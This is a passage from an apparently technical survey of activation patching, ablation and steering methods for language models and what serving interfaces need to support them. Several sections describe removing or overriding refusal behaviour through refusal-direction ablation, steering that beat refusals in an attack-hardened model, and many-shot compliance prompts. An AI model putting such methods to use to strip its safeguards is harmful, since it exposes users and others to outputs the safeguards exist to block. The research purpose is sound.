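4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important part until reaching the network's inputs, then compute the output from this mixture of values.
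5. Average the loss over many reference inputs and compare it with the normal loss.

The third number in this example feeds into several parts, and each part may receive it from a different input. The interface must therefore allow writes to individual connections, as in path patching, and provide stored activations from many runs. The number of separate paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues say the full method is often impractical. Redwood Research used it on small transformers, including one that checks whether parentheses balance.

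The server also needs a record of which inputs count as equivalent. Users can work this out from the text and upload a label for each input, such as "first number above 3". The server can then draw from the right group without being given the explanation.

Redwood Research acknowledges that passing the test doesn't prove the explanation, because the test checks only that supposedly equivalent inputs are interchangeable. An explanation that is correct for every real input can also fail. If the first two numbers were always equal in the dataset, scrubbing could still combine A's activation for a 5 with B's activation for a 9, and the network might do badly on that mixture.

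### Components that compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because other components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time and measured how much each of the other layers then contributed directly to the answer's logit.

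When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that had contributed 10 would lower the logit by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice.

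Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and found that compensation varied greatly between heads and tokens, so the 70% figure is not a general correction factor. On some tokens, compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that measures its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If S′ is the factor after the ablation, then

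change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the answer's logit is 20, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11, so a 2% change in size hides most of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation. They closely examined one head on the tokens where it contributed most, and found that zero ablation shrank the factor every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resampling 90.66% of the time. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the factor at its original value. Holding it fixed is possible only if the interface offers the factor as a site.

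Another part comes from layers that normally cancel some of what earlier layers add. If one component adds 10 to a logit and a later one subtracts 7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reverse the output of the layer just before them in five of seven open model families. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer's output could switch from opposing it to partly replacing it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so compensation in GPT-2 may not be a good guide to newer models.

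A researcher can expose backup components by ablating them together with the original. The IOI circuit has heads that copy the right name and backup heads that take over when those are missing, so ablating either group alone understates its importance. The researcher can find backups without testing every pair of components by ablating one component, reading the outputs of later ones, and then also ablating any that now contribute more. This requires an interface that can make several writes in one pass and read the resulting values.

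Joint ablations do more general damage than single ones, so they need a control. Li and Subramani compare each ablated circuit with a random set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and with the circuits for other tasks. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with the other method by 5.4 points more.

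## Steering: adding, removing or clamping a direction

Steering changes an activation along one direction and leaves the rest as the model computed it, whereas the ablations in the last section mostly overwrite a whole activation. The direction usually stands for a property people can name, such as a cheerful tone or a tendency to refuse.

### Four operations on one vector

Let h be the activation, v a direction of length one, and v·h the component of h along v. The table shows the common operations applied to two activations, (5, 5) and (−1, 7), with v = (0.6, 0.8). Their components along v are initially 7 and 5.

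| Operation | Formula | (5, 5) becomes | (−1, 7) becomes | New components along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 2 | h + αv | (6.2, 6.6) | (0.2, 8.6) | 9 and 7 |
| Directional ablation | h − (v·h)v | (0.8, −0.6) | (−4, 3) | 0 and 0 |
| Clamping to s = 10 | h + (s − v·h)v | (6.8, 7.4) | (2, 11) | 10 and 10 |
| Conditional addition, α = 2 | h + αv if a test succeeds, otherwise h | (6.2, 6.6) | (−1, 7) | 9 and 5 |

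Adding a vector shifts any two activations by the same amount, so the difference between their components along the direction is still available to later layers. Clamping erases that difference by setting both components to the same value. Directional ablation is clamping to zero, and it shares the weakness of zero ablation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the result may not be a meaningful activation, and reports that one model started writing nonsense. Clamping to a value typical of ordinary text seems safer.

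The test in the last row comes from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CAST, the conditional method in the PatchBench comparison. The test measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto the condition vector c. With c = (1, 0), the similarity is 0.71 for h = (5, 5) and 0.14 for h = (−1, 7), so a threshold of 0.5 selects only (5, 5) for steering.

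Clamping often targets features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active a feature is, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. To clamp a feature from its current value f to s, the software adds (s − f) times the decoder direction. Adding a feature's direction requires only that one vector, but to clamp the feature, the server also needs the encoder to compute f. In some SAEs, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' values, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing a single feature's value then requires the entire encoder matrix.

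### What α = 10 means

The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of v and the activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average length, or norm, of the residual stream at the steered layer in three models, and found about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 would be 29% of the average norm in the Llama model and 0.6% in the Qwen model. *Angular Steering* (2025) finds that norms also grow exponentially with depth in every model it tests.

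One remedy is to state the strength as a fraction of the norm, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does:

h + c‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the typical norm at that layer, and c = 0.1 means a push of 10% of that norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) still sets α but also reports c.

The fraction is easier to compare across models, but the same fraction may not be equally safe everywhere. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the activation norms at three layers were 244 to 391, while the average activations for emotional and neutral inputs were 33 to 59 apart. A push of one norm would have been about seven times that distance. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small model whose norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients then produced a push about 2.5 times as large, and the output became incoherent.

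The average norm also depends on which tokens are included. The Qwen figure of 1,577 is for prompt tokens, including those of the chat template. The average for generated tokens was about 840, so a push of 1,000 was 63% of the prompt-token average and 119% of the generated-token average.

An interface should therefore report the typical norm at each site, separately for prompt and generated tokens. For the residual stream of a 32-layer model, that is 64 numbers. Without them, users have to find a workable strength by trial and error, and the range of workable strengths may be narrow. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α grows, so a slight increase in α may turn almost no effect into a large one.

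### Making a vector from contrasting prompts

The standard recipe is difference of means. The user collects texts with and without some property, reads the activation of each at one layer and position, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average with the property) − (average without it)

Suppose two cheerful texts produce the activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), and two gloomy ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, 0). The second number varies between texts but not with mood, so it cancels. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 such pairs for each property they wanted to control in summaries, and read the activations at the last token of each text.

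The length of this vector also depends on the data. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at their natural length, but rescales them to a common norm when comparing methods of making them, so that a longer vector isn't mistaken for a better direction.

The choice of activations to read matters a lot. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure fixed in three models and varied only the source of the vector. The success rate is the share of answers that showed the target behaviour and were still readable.

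| Text the model read | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The answers were the worst source of steering vectors, even though they displayed the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that the best vectors come from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. An interface that reads only completed answers, or hides the template tokens at the end of the prompt, would not give access to that point.

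Steering thus requires reading activations somewhere, even though the write is simple. The server can return the activations or keep their average, as for mean ablation. The activations for 200 texts take about 1.6 megabytes at one layer and position, with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The user can also upload a vector, which must come from a copy of the same model. A vector from a different model generally won't work, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. Some methods optimise the vector instead, which requires gradients.

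Finding a good vector can also require many trial writes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed one candidate for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. They tested each by adding it and by ablating it, and rejected those that changed the model's output too much on ordinary requests.

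### Uploading a vector or choosing from a list

A provider could avoid reads and uploads by publishing a list of labelled features and letting users set their strengths. This is convenient, but the user depends on the provider's labels. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from a public list of SAE features, and found that steering with those features worked worse than difference of means on the same concepts. They partly blame the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and relabel features. Their results were much better, and came close to those of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. To use this method on a closed model, users would need to see which features are active on their own examples.

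A list also rules out vectors that nobody has labelled, including the random ones that serve as controls. But users who can combine features freely may be able to get around this restriction. The public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features per layer, and each activation vector has 2,304 numbers. If 2,304 of the feature directions are independent, some weighted sum of them equals any given vector, and a user who knows the directions can calculate the weights. To enforce the limit, a provider would have to cap the number of features per request or keep the directions secret.

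### The least write for each method

| Method | Read during the pass | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive addition | None | One layer |
| Clamping | The feature's current value | One layer |
| Directional ablation, as usually done | The component along v, at every write | Twice in every layer, at every position |
| Conditional steering (CAST) | A test at one layer, on the prompt | Several later layers, in every later pass |

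Directional ablation removes a direction at many points in the forward pass because later layers can write it back. Arditi and colleagues remove it before each attention block and each MLP block, which takes 64 writes per token in a 32-layer model. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) instead reduces bias at a single layer, by subtracting each activation's own component along the direction being removed.

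In CAST, the settings differ greatly between models. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues run the test at layer 7 and add vectors at layers 15 and 17 to 24. Useful thresholds lie between 0 and 0.1. For Zephyr, the test for harmful prompts runs at layer 2 and works best with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Some models get the vector when the similarity is above the threshold, and others when it is below. Lee and colleagues find these settings by searching over layers, thresholds and which side of the threshold triggers steering. This search is possible only if the interface returns the similarities or runs the search itself. The server also has to store the result of the test until the answer is complete.

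The condition greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector on every prompt raised these rates to 98.0% and 91.8%. Adding it only when the condition was met gave 83.3% and 2.4%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, though, which are easier to tell from harmful ones than the harmless prompts in PatchBench are, and CAST did worse on PatchBench.

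### Which steering writes are weight edits in disguise

Two of these methods need no write access if someone can change the model's weights instead.

**Constant addition is a bias.** An MLP block ends by multiplying its neuron values m by a matrix W and adding a bias b, which is zero in many models. If the user adds αv to the stream after the block, the new stream is

h + Wm + b + αv = h + Wm + (b + αv)

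Replacing b with b + αv therefore has exactly the same effect, provided that the steering applies at every position and in every pass. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains steering vectors on this basis. Most weight edits, however, can't be reproduced by adding a constant vector. Changing W by ΔW adds ΔWm, which differs from token to token, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out for image generators.

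**Full directional ablation is a projection of the weights.** Suppose the software has already removed v from the stream, so v·h = 0, and the next block adds Wm. Removing v again gives

h + Wm − v(v·Wm) = h + (W − vvᵀW)m

The matrix in brackets is W with v removed from each of its columns. With the v from the first table, a column (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), just as the activation did. The block's output is a weighted sum of these columns, so it can't contain v either. If we edit the embeddings in the same way, the stream starts without v and stays without it through every layer. The edit must cover everything that writes to the stream: the token embeddings, any position embeddings, the last matrix of each attention and MLP block, and their biases. In a mixture-of-experts model, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) edits each expert's matrix separately.

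The same argument applies to clamping v·h to s at every layer and position. We project v out of all these weights, then add sv to every embedding, and nothing later can change the component along v.

Both derivations assume that a block adds its output directly to the residual stream. Gemma-2 first normalises the output and rescales each coordinate, so the bias would have to come after that step, and the rescaling could reintroduce some of v into an output that had none.

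Writes at chosen positions have no equivalent bias, because every position passes through the same weights. A bias that changes the activation at "Colosseum" also changes the one at "in". Steering that starts only when the model begins its answer has no equivalent bias either, since the prompt goes through the same weights. A bias also can't reproduce a conditional write. In the first table, the condition adds 2v to one activation and nothing to the other, whereas a bias adds the same vector to both. A larger network could learn to carry out the test, but that would mean adding components to the model rather than folding a vector into its existing weights.

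A provider could therefore offer constant steering by storing one small bias per user, and full directional ablation by running an edited copy of the model. Any intervention that depends on position or content requires writing to the activations during the forward pass.

### Steering against prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is prompting. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared the two on 500 concepts, in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept using a separate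 set of instructions.

Prompting beat all the steering methods on average until May 2026, when *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presented a method called FLAS. The table shows results for steering at layer 20, including HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a large network produces a vector from a description of the concept.

| Method | 2B, concepts seen in training | 9B, concepts seen in training | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
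|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | – | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS trains a small network g that reads the current activation and a description of the concept c, and returns a direction to move in. The software applies it in N steps, normally three:

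h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) · g(h(k), kT/N, c)

T sets the overall strength. If g always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to ordinary addition with α = T. But g is recomputed from the new activation after each step, so the path can bend, and it is computed separately for each token, so each token can move differently. The movements of different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 1 for a fixed vector. With one step, the smaller model's score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837, which was still higher than the score for prompting.

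The lead over prompting is large in the smaller model. In the larger model it is 0.022 on new concepts, which is close to a tie. Jin and colleagues found more variation than that between different samples of 100 concepts in the smaller model. All-layer Prompt Steering Replacement also beat prompting on AxBench.

Simple vectors do better on some other tasks. Braun and colleagues found that these vectors controlled the sentiment and topic of summaries more strongly than prompts did in small models, and about as well in large ones. Combining moderate steering with a prompt worked best. Steering strengths above 2 led to invented facts, then to repetition. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method does worse than prompting on AxBench but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

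The AxBench score also leaves out much of the harm that steering can do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's checks for side effects cover only instruction following and fluency. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, FLAS had to include numbers in an explanation of why stars are hard to see in cities. Its answer attributed a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency, and it scored well above the prompted answer, which had too few numbers. The grading did not check whether the count was true. Steering can also weaken reasoning and retrieval. *Don't Lose Focus*, by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, attributes much of this to the steering vector drawing attention away from important tokens. Protecting the attention to those tokens reduced the damage five- to sevenfold and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

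Saving computation is not a strong reason to choose steering over prompting either. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that a 100-token steering prompt adds about 0.06% to the computation in a context of 4,096 tokens. A fixed vector adds even less, but both amounts are negligible. The steering method FLAS increased the time per generated token by 52% in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one.

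FLAS also requires much more from an interface than a vector does. The server has to run the user's network on every token, and the network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger. It includes an attention block, so it needs information about earlier tokens as well as the current one. Training it requires gradients through all the layers above the edit. A provider could instead train the network and let users supply only a description of the concept and a value of T. This interface would be much narrower than free write access. It would be enough for someone who wants to control the model's style, but researchers couldn't use it to test a direction of their own.

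### States that no prompt produces

Researchers often use steering experiments as evidence about what a model might do in ordinary use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that steering puts the model in a state that no prompt could produce. Only finitely many prompts fit within a model's context length, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. To match one of them, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points, and they prove that this has probability zero for difference-of-means vectors. Someone could construct a vector that reproduces another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next.

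They also searched for matching prompts in three models with up to about a billion parameters, using an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally.

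The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies to a vector of any length. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would also produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, yet the model would behave as before. It matters more whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Real models round their numbers, but the search gave similar results in a heavily rounded model.

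Putting up to 64 examples of compliance in the prompt eventually got a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, as steering had. But with more examples, the activations moved further from the steered ones. Text and steering therefore seem to produce similar behaviour through different activations, although a long prefix would probably move the activations in any case. There is stronger support for the practical warning that success with a vector is poor evidence that a user with only a chat window could get the same result. In a model trained to withstand attacks on its activations, steering overcame refusals in 91% of cases, while a simple text attack that worked on most of the other models never did.

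Controls can rule out the possibility that any vector of the same length would have had the same effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* repeats its edits with random vectors of equal length, 50 of them at its main setting. If these change the behaviour as much as the chosen vector does, the chosen direction explains little of the effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also checks that a vector for Paris raises the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo. Neither control shows that a prompt could reach the steered state. Keeping v·h within the range that occurs in real text makes the state more plausible, but requires reading activations on a sample of ordinary prompts. The random-vector control requires that users can upload arbitrary vectors, unless the server draws them and reports the random seed.

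## Keeping an edit in force while the model generates text

A 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes, and users usually want a steering vector to affect the whole answer. They therefore have to specify which passes to edit, as well as the site and the positions. The key-value cache determines whether editing one pass is enough.

### One edit through three decoding steps

Suppose a user adds a vector to h[10,2], the activation at "Colosseum" after layer 10, while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". During prefill, the edit changes the keys and values that layers 11 to 32 compute at position 2. It also changes those of layers 12 to 32 at positions 3 and 4, because "is" and "in" attend to "Colosseum" in layer 11. The software stores all of these in the cache, and the user removes the hook. Generation then continues as follows:

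1. The first decoding pass runs the new token at position 5. Up to layer 10, its activations are what they would be for that token without the edit. In layer 11 it attends to the changed key and value at position 2, so h[11,5] changes, and so do the keys and values stored for position 5 from layer 12 on.
2. The second pass runs position 6, which can attend to changed entries at positions 2 to 5.
3. The third pass runs position 7, which can attend to changed entries at positions 2 to 6.

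A single write to the prompt can therefore affect every later token, but the effect may be small if those tokens attend only weakly to "Colosseum".

Without a cache, the second pass processes all five tokens and computes h[10,2] again. If the hook is gone, the new value is unedited, and the only remaining effect of the edit is the token the model chose in the first pass. To get the same result as with a cache, the software has to repeat the edit at position 2 in every pass. The additions don't accumulate, because each pass recomputes the activation before the edit is applied.

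### Prompt, generated tokens or both

| Schedule | First new token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Affected | Attend to edited prompt tokens |
| Generated tokens only | Not affected | Receive the edit and attend to earlier edited tokens |
| Both | Affected | Receive the edit and attend to edited tokens throughout |

The model predicts the first new token at the last prompt position. Steering only the generated tokens therefore leaves that first token unchanged, which matters if it is "Sorry" and begins a refusal. Steering the last prompt position too solves this.

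*vLLM-lens*, a plugin for reading and changing activations in vLLM, includes an example that edits activations only in the prompt. The code writes a vector at one specified prompt position, and the model then generates up to 50 tokens without further edits. Steering experiments more often edit the activations at each generated token.

Removing a hook halfway through an answer stops new edits but doesn't undo the old ones. If the user steers the first 100 generated tokens, the changed keys and values for those tokens stay in the cache, and token 101 can attend to all of them. To continue the same text from an unedited cache, the software has to discard those entries and run the 100 tokens again without the edit.

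### When a pass contains only one token

A hook that works in prefill can go wrong in the next pass. In prefill, a ten-token prompt gives the hook an array with ten positions, but each decoding pass gives it an array with one. Counting from zero, as code does, here is what four ways of choosing the position do:

| Code | Prefill, ten tokens | Each decoding pass |
|---|---|---|
| `output[:, 5] += v` | Edits position 6 | Stops with an error |
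| `output[:, 5:6] += v` | Edits position 6 | Does nothing |
| `output[:, 0] += v` | Edits position 1 | Edits the new token |
| `output[:, -1] += v` | Edits position 10 | Edits the new token |

The error in the first row is the least harmful mistake because the user notices it. The last row is more dangerous because someone who meant to edit only the last prompt token has steered the whole answer, and the result may look like an unusually strong effect from a single position. Without a cache, the same line of code edits the newest token in each pass, but the model recomputes all earlier tokens without the edit.

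One remedy is to skip any pass that contains a single token. This can fail on a server, where prefill can also have a pass of length one. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how serving engines split long prompts into chunks and run each in a separate pass, so index 5 in the second chunk is not position 6 of the prompt. Goodfire's software adds an offset for each chunk to recover the absolute position. A hook can do the same by counting the tokens it has already seen:

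```python
start = 0    # tokens processed before this pass

def edit(module, args, output):
    global start
    n = output.shape[1]
    if start <= 5 < start + n:
        output[:, 5 - start] += v
    start += n
```

The user has to reset the counter for each prompt. If the server reuses part of an earlier request's cache, the counter must start at the number of reused tokens.

### Patching after two runs diverge

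Patching has another problem during generation, because the source and destination runs soon contain different text. After "The Louvre is in", the model generates "Paris" at position 5, and after "The Colosseum is in" it generates "Rome". Copying h[10,5] from one run to the other would replace information about one word with information about another. By position 30, one run may be in the middle of a place name while the other has reached a full stop or ended, so there is no obvious activation to copy.

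Researchers can avoid this in three ways:

| Design | Measurement | Passes per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the prompt and stop after one token | Logits of the possible answers | 1 |
| Give both runs the same continuation | Probability of the supplied text | 1 |
| Patch the prompt and generate freely | Behaviour in the whole answer | One per token |

Generating one token is enough to test whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris", but not to test behaviour that shows only over a whole answer, such as keeping to a word limit.

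A forced continuation keeps the positions aligned. If the user adds "a city known for its" to both prompts, each position after the landmark contains the same token in both runs, and the user can patch any of them. The model can process the whole text in one pass because it doesn't have to choose any tokens. However, the model may never have written the supplied text on its own. The interface also has to return the probability of each supplied token, which many text interfaces don't do.

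Free generation measures the behaviour itself but takes far more computation. The earlier sweep of 1,200 patches would take 600,000 forward passes if each answer were 500 tokens long. The results are also harder to interpret, because a tiny change in the logits can replace one word, and everything after that word may then be different.

### Patching prompts in a reasoning model

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, using the same weights in both modes. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared the two modes on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. On between 10% and 20% of the prompts, the model passed in one mode and failed in the other. Reasoning first tended to help with "Planning" constraints, such as a minimum number of words, and to hurt with "Precision" constraints, such as using no commas.

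Senthil Kumar then tried to repair 215 of these failures (59 Planning and 156 Precision) by patching, across four models. For each failure, he stored the model's activations on the prompt in the mode that had passed, then ran the model in the mode that had failed, writing the stored values over the output of one attention block, one MLP block or one whole layer. The patch covered only the prompt tokens, and the model then generated up to 4,096 tokens without further patching. The hook was called on every forward pass but did nothing on single-token passes, because it would otherwise have overwritten the generated tokens' activations with those from the prompt.

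The largest model has 40 layers, so each failure required generating 120 complete answers. The table shows how often the new answer satisfied the constraint, averaged over layers. The rates for attention and MLP patches differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the table combines them as patches of one block.

| Model | Planning, one block | Planning, whole layer | Precision, one block | Precision, whole layer |
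|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 23% | 23% | 32% | 31% |
| 4B | 40% | 40% | 58% | 59% |
| 8B | 20% | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| 14B | 14% | 14% | 43% | 44% |

52% of the Precision failures and 31% of the Planning failures were repaired by at least one attention or MLP patch. Senthil Kumar suggests that the prompt's activations often contain the information that Precision constraints need, whereas some of the benefit for Planning comes from computation during the reasoning.

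The prompt format casts serious doubt on this interpretation. To turn thinking off, the chat template adds an empty reasoning block at the end of the prompt. The prompt with thinking on is therefore identical to the beginning of the prompt with thinking off, and the patch covers only the positions they share. A token's activations never depend on later tokens, so both runs should have the same activations at these positions, apart from rounding, and the patch would replace each value with itself.

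The results look like those of a patch that does nothing. Overwriting a whole layer should have a much larger effect than overwriting one block's output, but the rates are almost the same. If any attention or MLP patch repaired a failure, more than three quarters of those patches did. The repaired answers may come from rounding differences that changed one word and then the rest of the text, or from differences between the original run and the repeat. Either cause could also explain the higher rates for Precision, where a failure may depend on a single comma. Generating each failed answer again without a patch would show how many pass anyway.

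### Steering over twenty turns

In a conversation, an edit can persist from one answer to the next. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3-8B. Each conversation had 20 turns of up to 300 tokens, and the software kept the cache throughout. The test covered five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations, with six conversations per concept for each method. After the first turn, the user asked follow-up questions that relied on earlier answers.

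A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table shows the average share of replies that scored at least 1 over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
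| Contrastive addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| PCA | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% |
| SEA | 2% → 0% | 100% → 98% | 2% → 0% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive addition uses the difference-of-means vector from the last section. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces CCS, a method that removes directions along which texts about other concepts also vary.

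Contrastive addition kept the concept, but the model lost fluency and began repeating itself. Under the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent, but the model gradually stopped following the instruction. CCS ended nine points ahead of the system prompt, a small lead for a test with 30 conversations and five concepts. Repeating the instruction in each user message would have been a stronger baseline.

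One possible reason for the loss of fluency is that the edits build up. Each new token receives the vector and also attends to the changed keys and values of earlier steered tokens. But CCS added its vector at each generated token with the same code as contrastive addition, and differed only in the vector and its tuned strength, so the choice of vector matters a lot. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on the first turn, so a strength that suited one reply may have been too high for twenty replies.

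Repetitive text could also cause more repetition even without changed keys and values. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the text of the earlier replies but recompute their cache entries without the vector before each new turn. This requires an interface that lets the user choose whether to keep or rebuild the cache. Letting the vector's strength change from turn to turn would also help, since the paper suggests that longer conversations may need a vector that fades over time.

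### Writing to the cache directly

If an edit persists only through stored keys and values, a user could also change those directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* does this once, after prefill, to make models reason step by step. At a chosen position and in every layer, it replaces the stored key K and value V with

K* = K + c_K · S_K
V* = V + c_V · S_V

S_K and S_V are computed in the same way as an ordinary steering vector, by taking the difference in means between positive and negative prompts, but they use stored keys and values. The positive prompts contain worked examples with reasoning, and the negative prompts contain the same examples with answers only. The constants c_K and c_V set the strengths of S_K and S_V.

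If a later token gives the edited position 5% of its attention and c_V is 6, the value change adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 times S_V to the attention head's output. The key change instead alters how much attention the position gets. If it raises the position's score by 0.7, its attention weight roughly doubles relative to the other positions, since e^0.7 is about 2.

A cache write, unlike an ordinary write, changes stored values that the model won't process again, so the changes at the edited position don't compound from layer to layer. Later tokens can still carry the effects forward.

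*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* normally edits the cached key and value of the last prompt token. But by the time the software has stored them, the model has already used that token to choose the first word of the answer. The method therefore adds a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The software edits the cache before running this extra token. The extra token can attend to the edited key and value, so the edit can affect the first word.

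Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with cache steering or no steering, and about 15 with ordinary steering at every decoding pass. Adding a vector takes very little computation, so most of the extra time probably comes from running a Python hook in each pass. A server that builds the write into the model's own computation could avoid much of it. Cache steering still made whole answers take nearly twice as long as without steering, because it increased the average answer of Llama-3.1-8B from 156 to 297 tokens.

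The accuracy results are mixed. The researchers tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks, which gives 24 comparisons.

| Cache steering compared with | Higher accuracy in |
|---|---|
| No steering, always taking the likeliest token | 20 of 24 |
| No steering, sampling tokens at random | 14 of 24 |
| Ordinary steering | 19 of 24 |
| Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt | 13 of 24 |

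Many of the differences are small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cache steering with random sampling improved only one of the six models, by 0.17 percentage points. On a subset of harder mathematics problems, cache steering raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On difficult science questions, both methods raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%.

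The method needs very little access during generation, but it does require the unusual ability to read and write stored keys and values in every layer. According to an automated reply in the vLLM forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, vLLM has no public interface for this.

### When requests share a cache

Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. With prefix caching, the engine stores the keys and values for this text and reuses them when a later request begins with it. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives an example of a three-turn conversation in which reuse reduces the number of tokens to process from 20 to 8.

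vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the engine decides that two beginnings match. It divides the text into blocks and gives each full block a key, computed from the block's tokens, the previous block's key and some extra information. The extra information covers images and fine-tuned adapters, for example, but not activation edits. An edited block and an unedited one with the same tokens therefore get the same key. This can go wrong in two ways.

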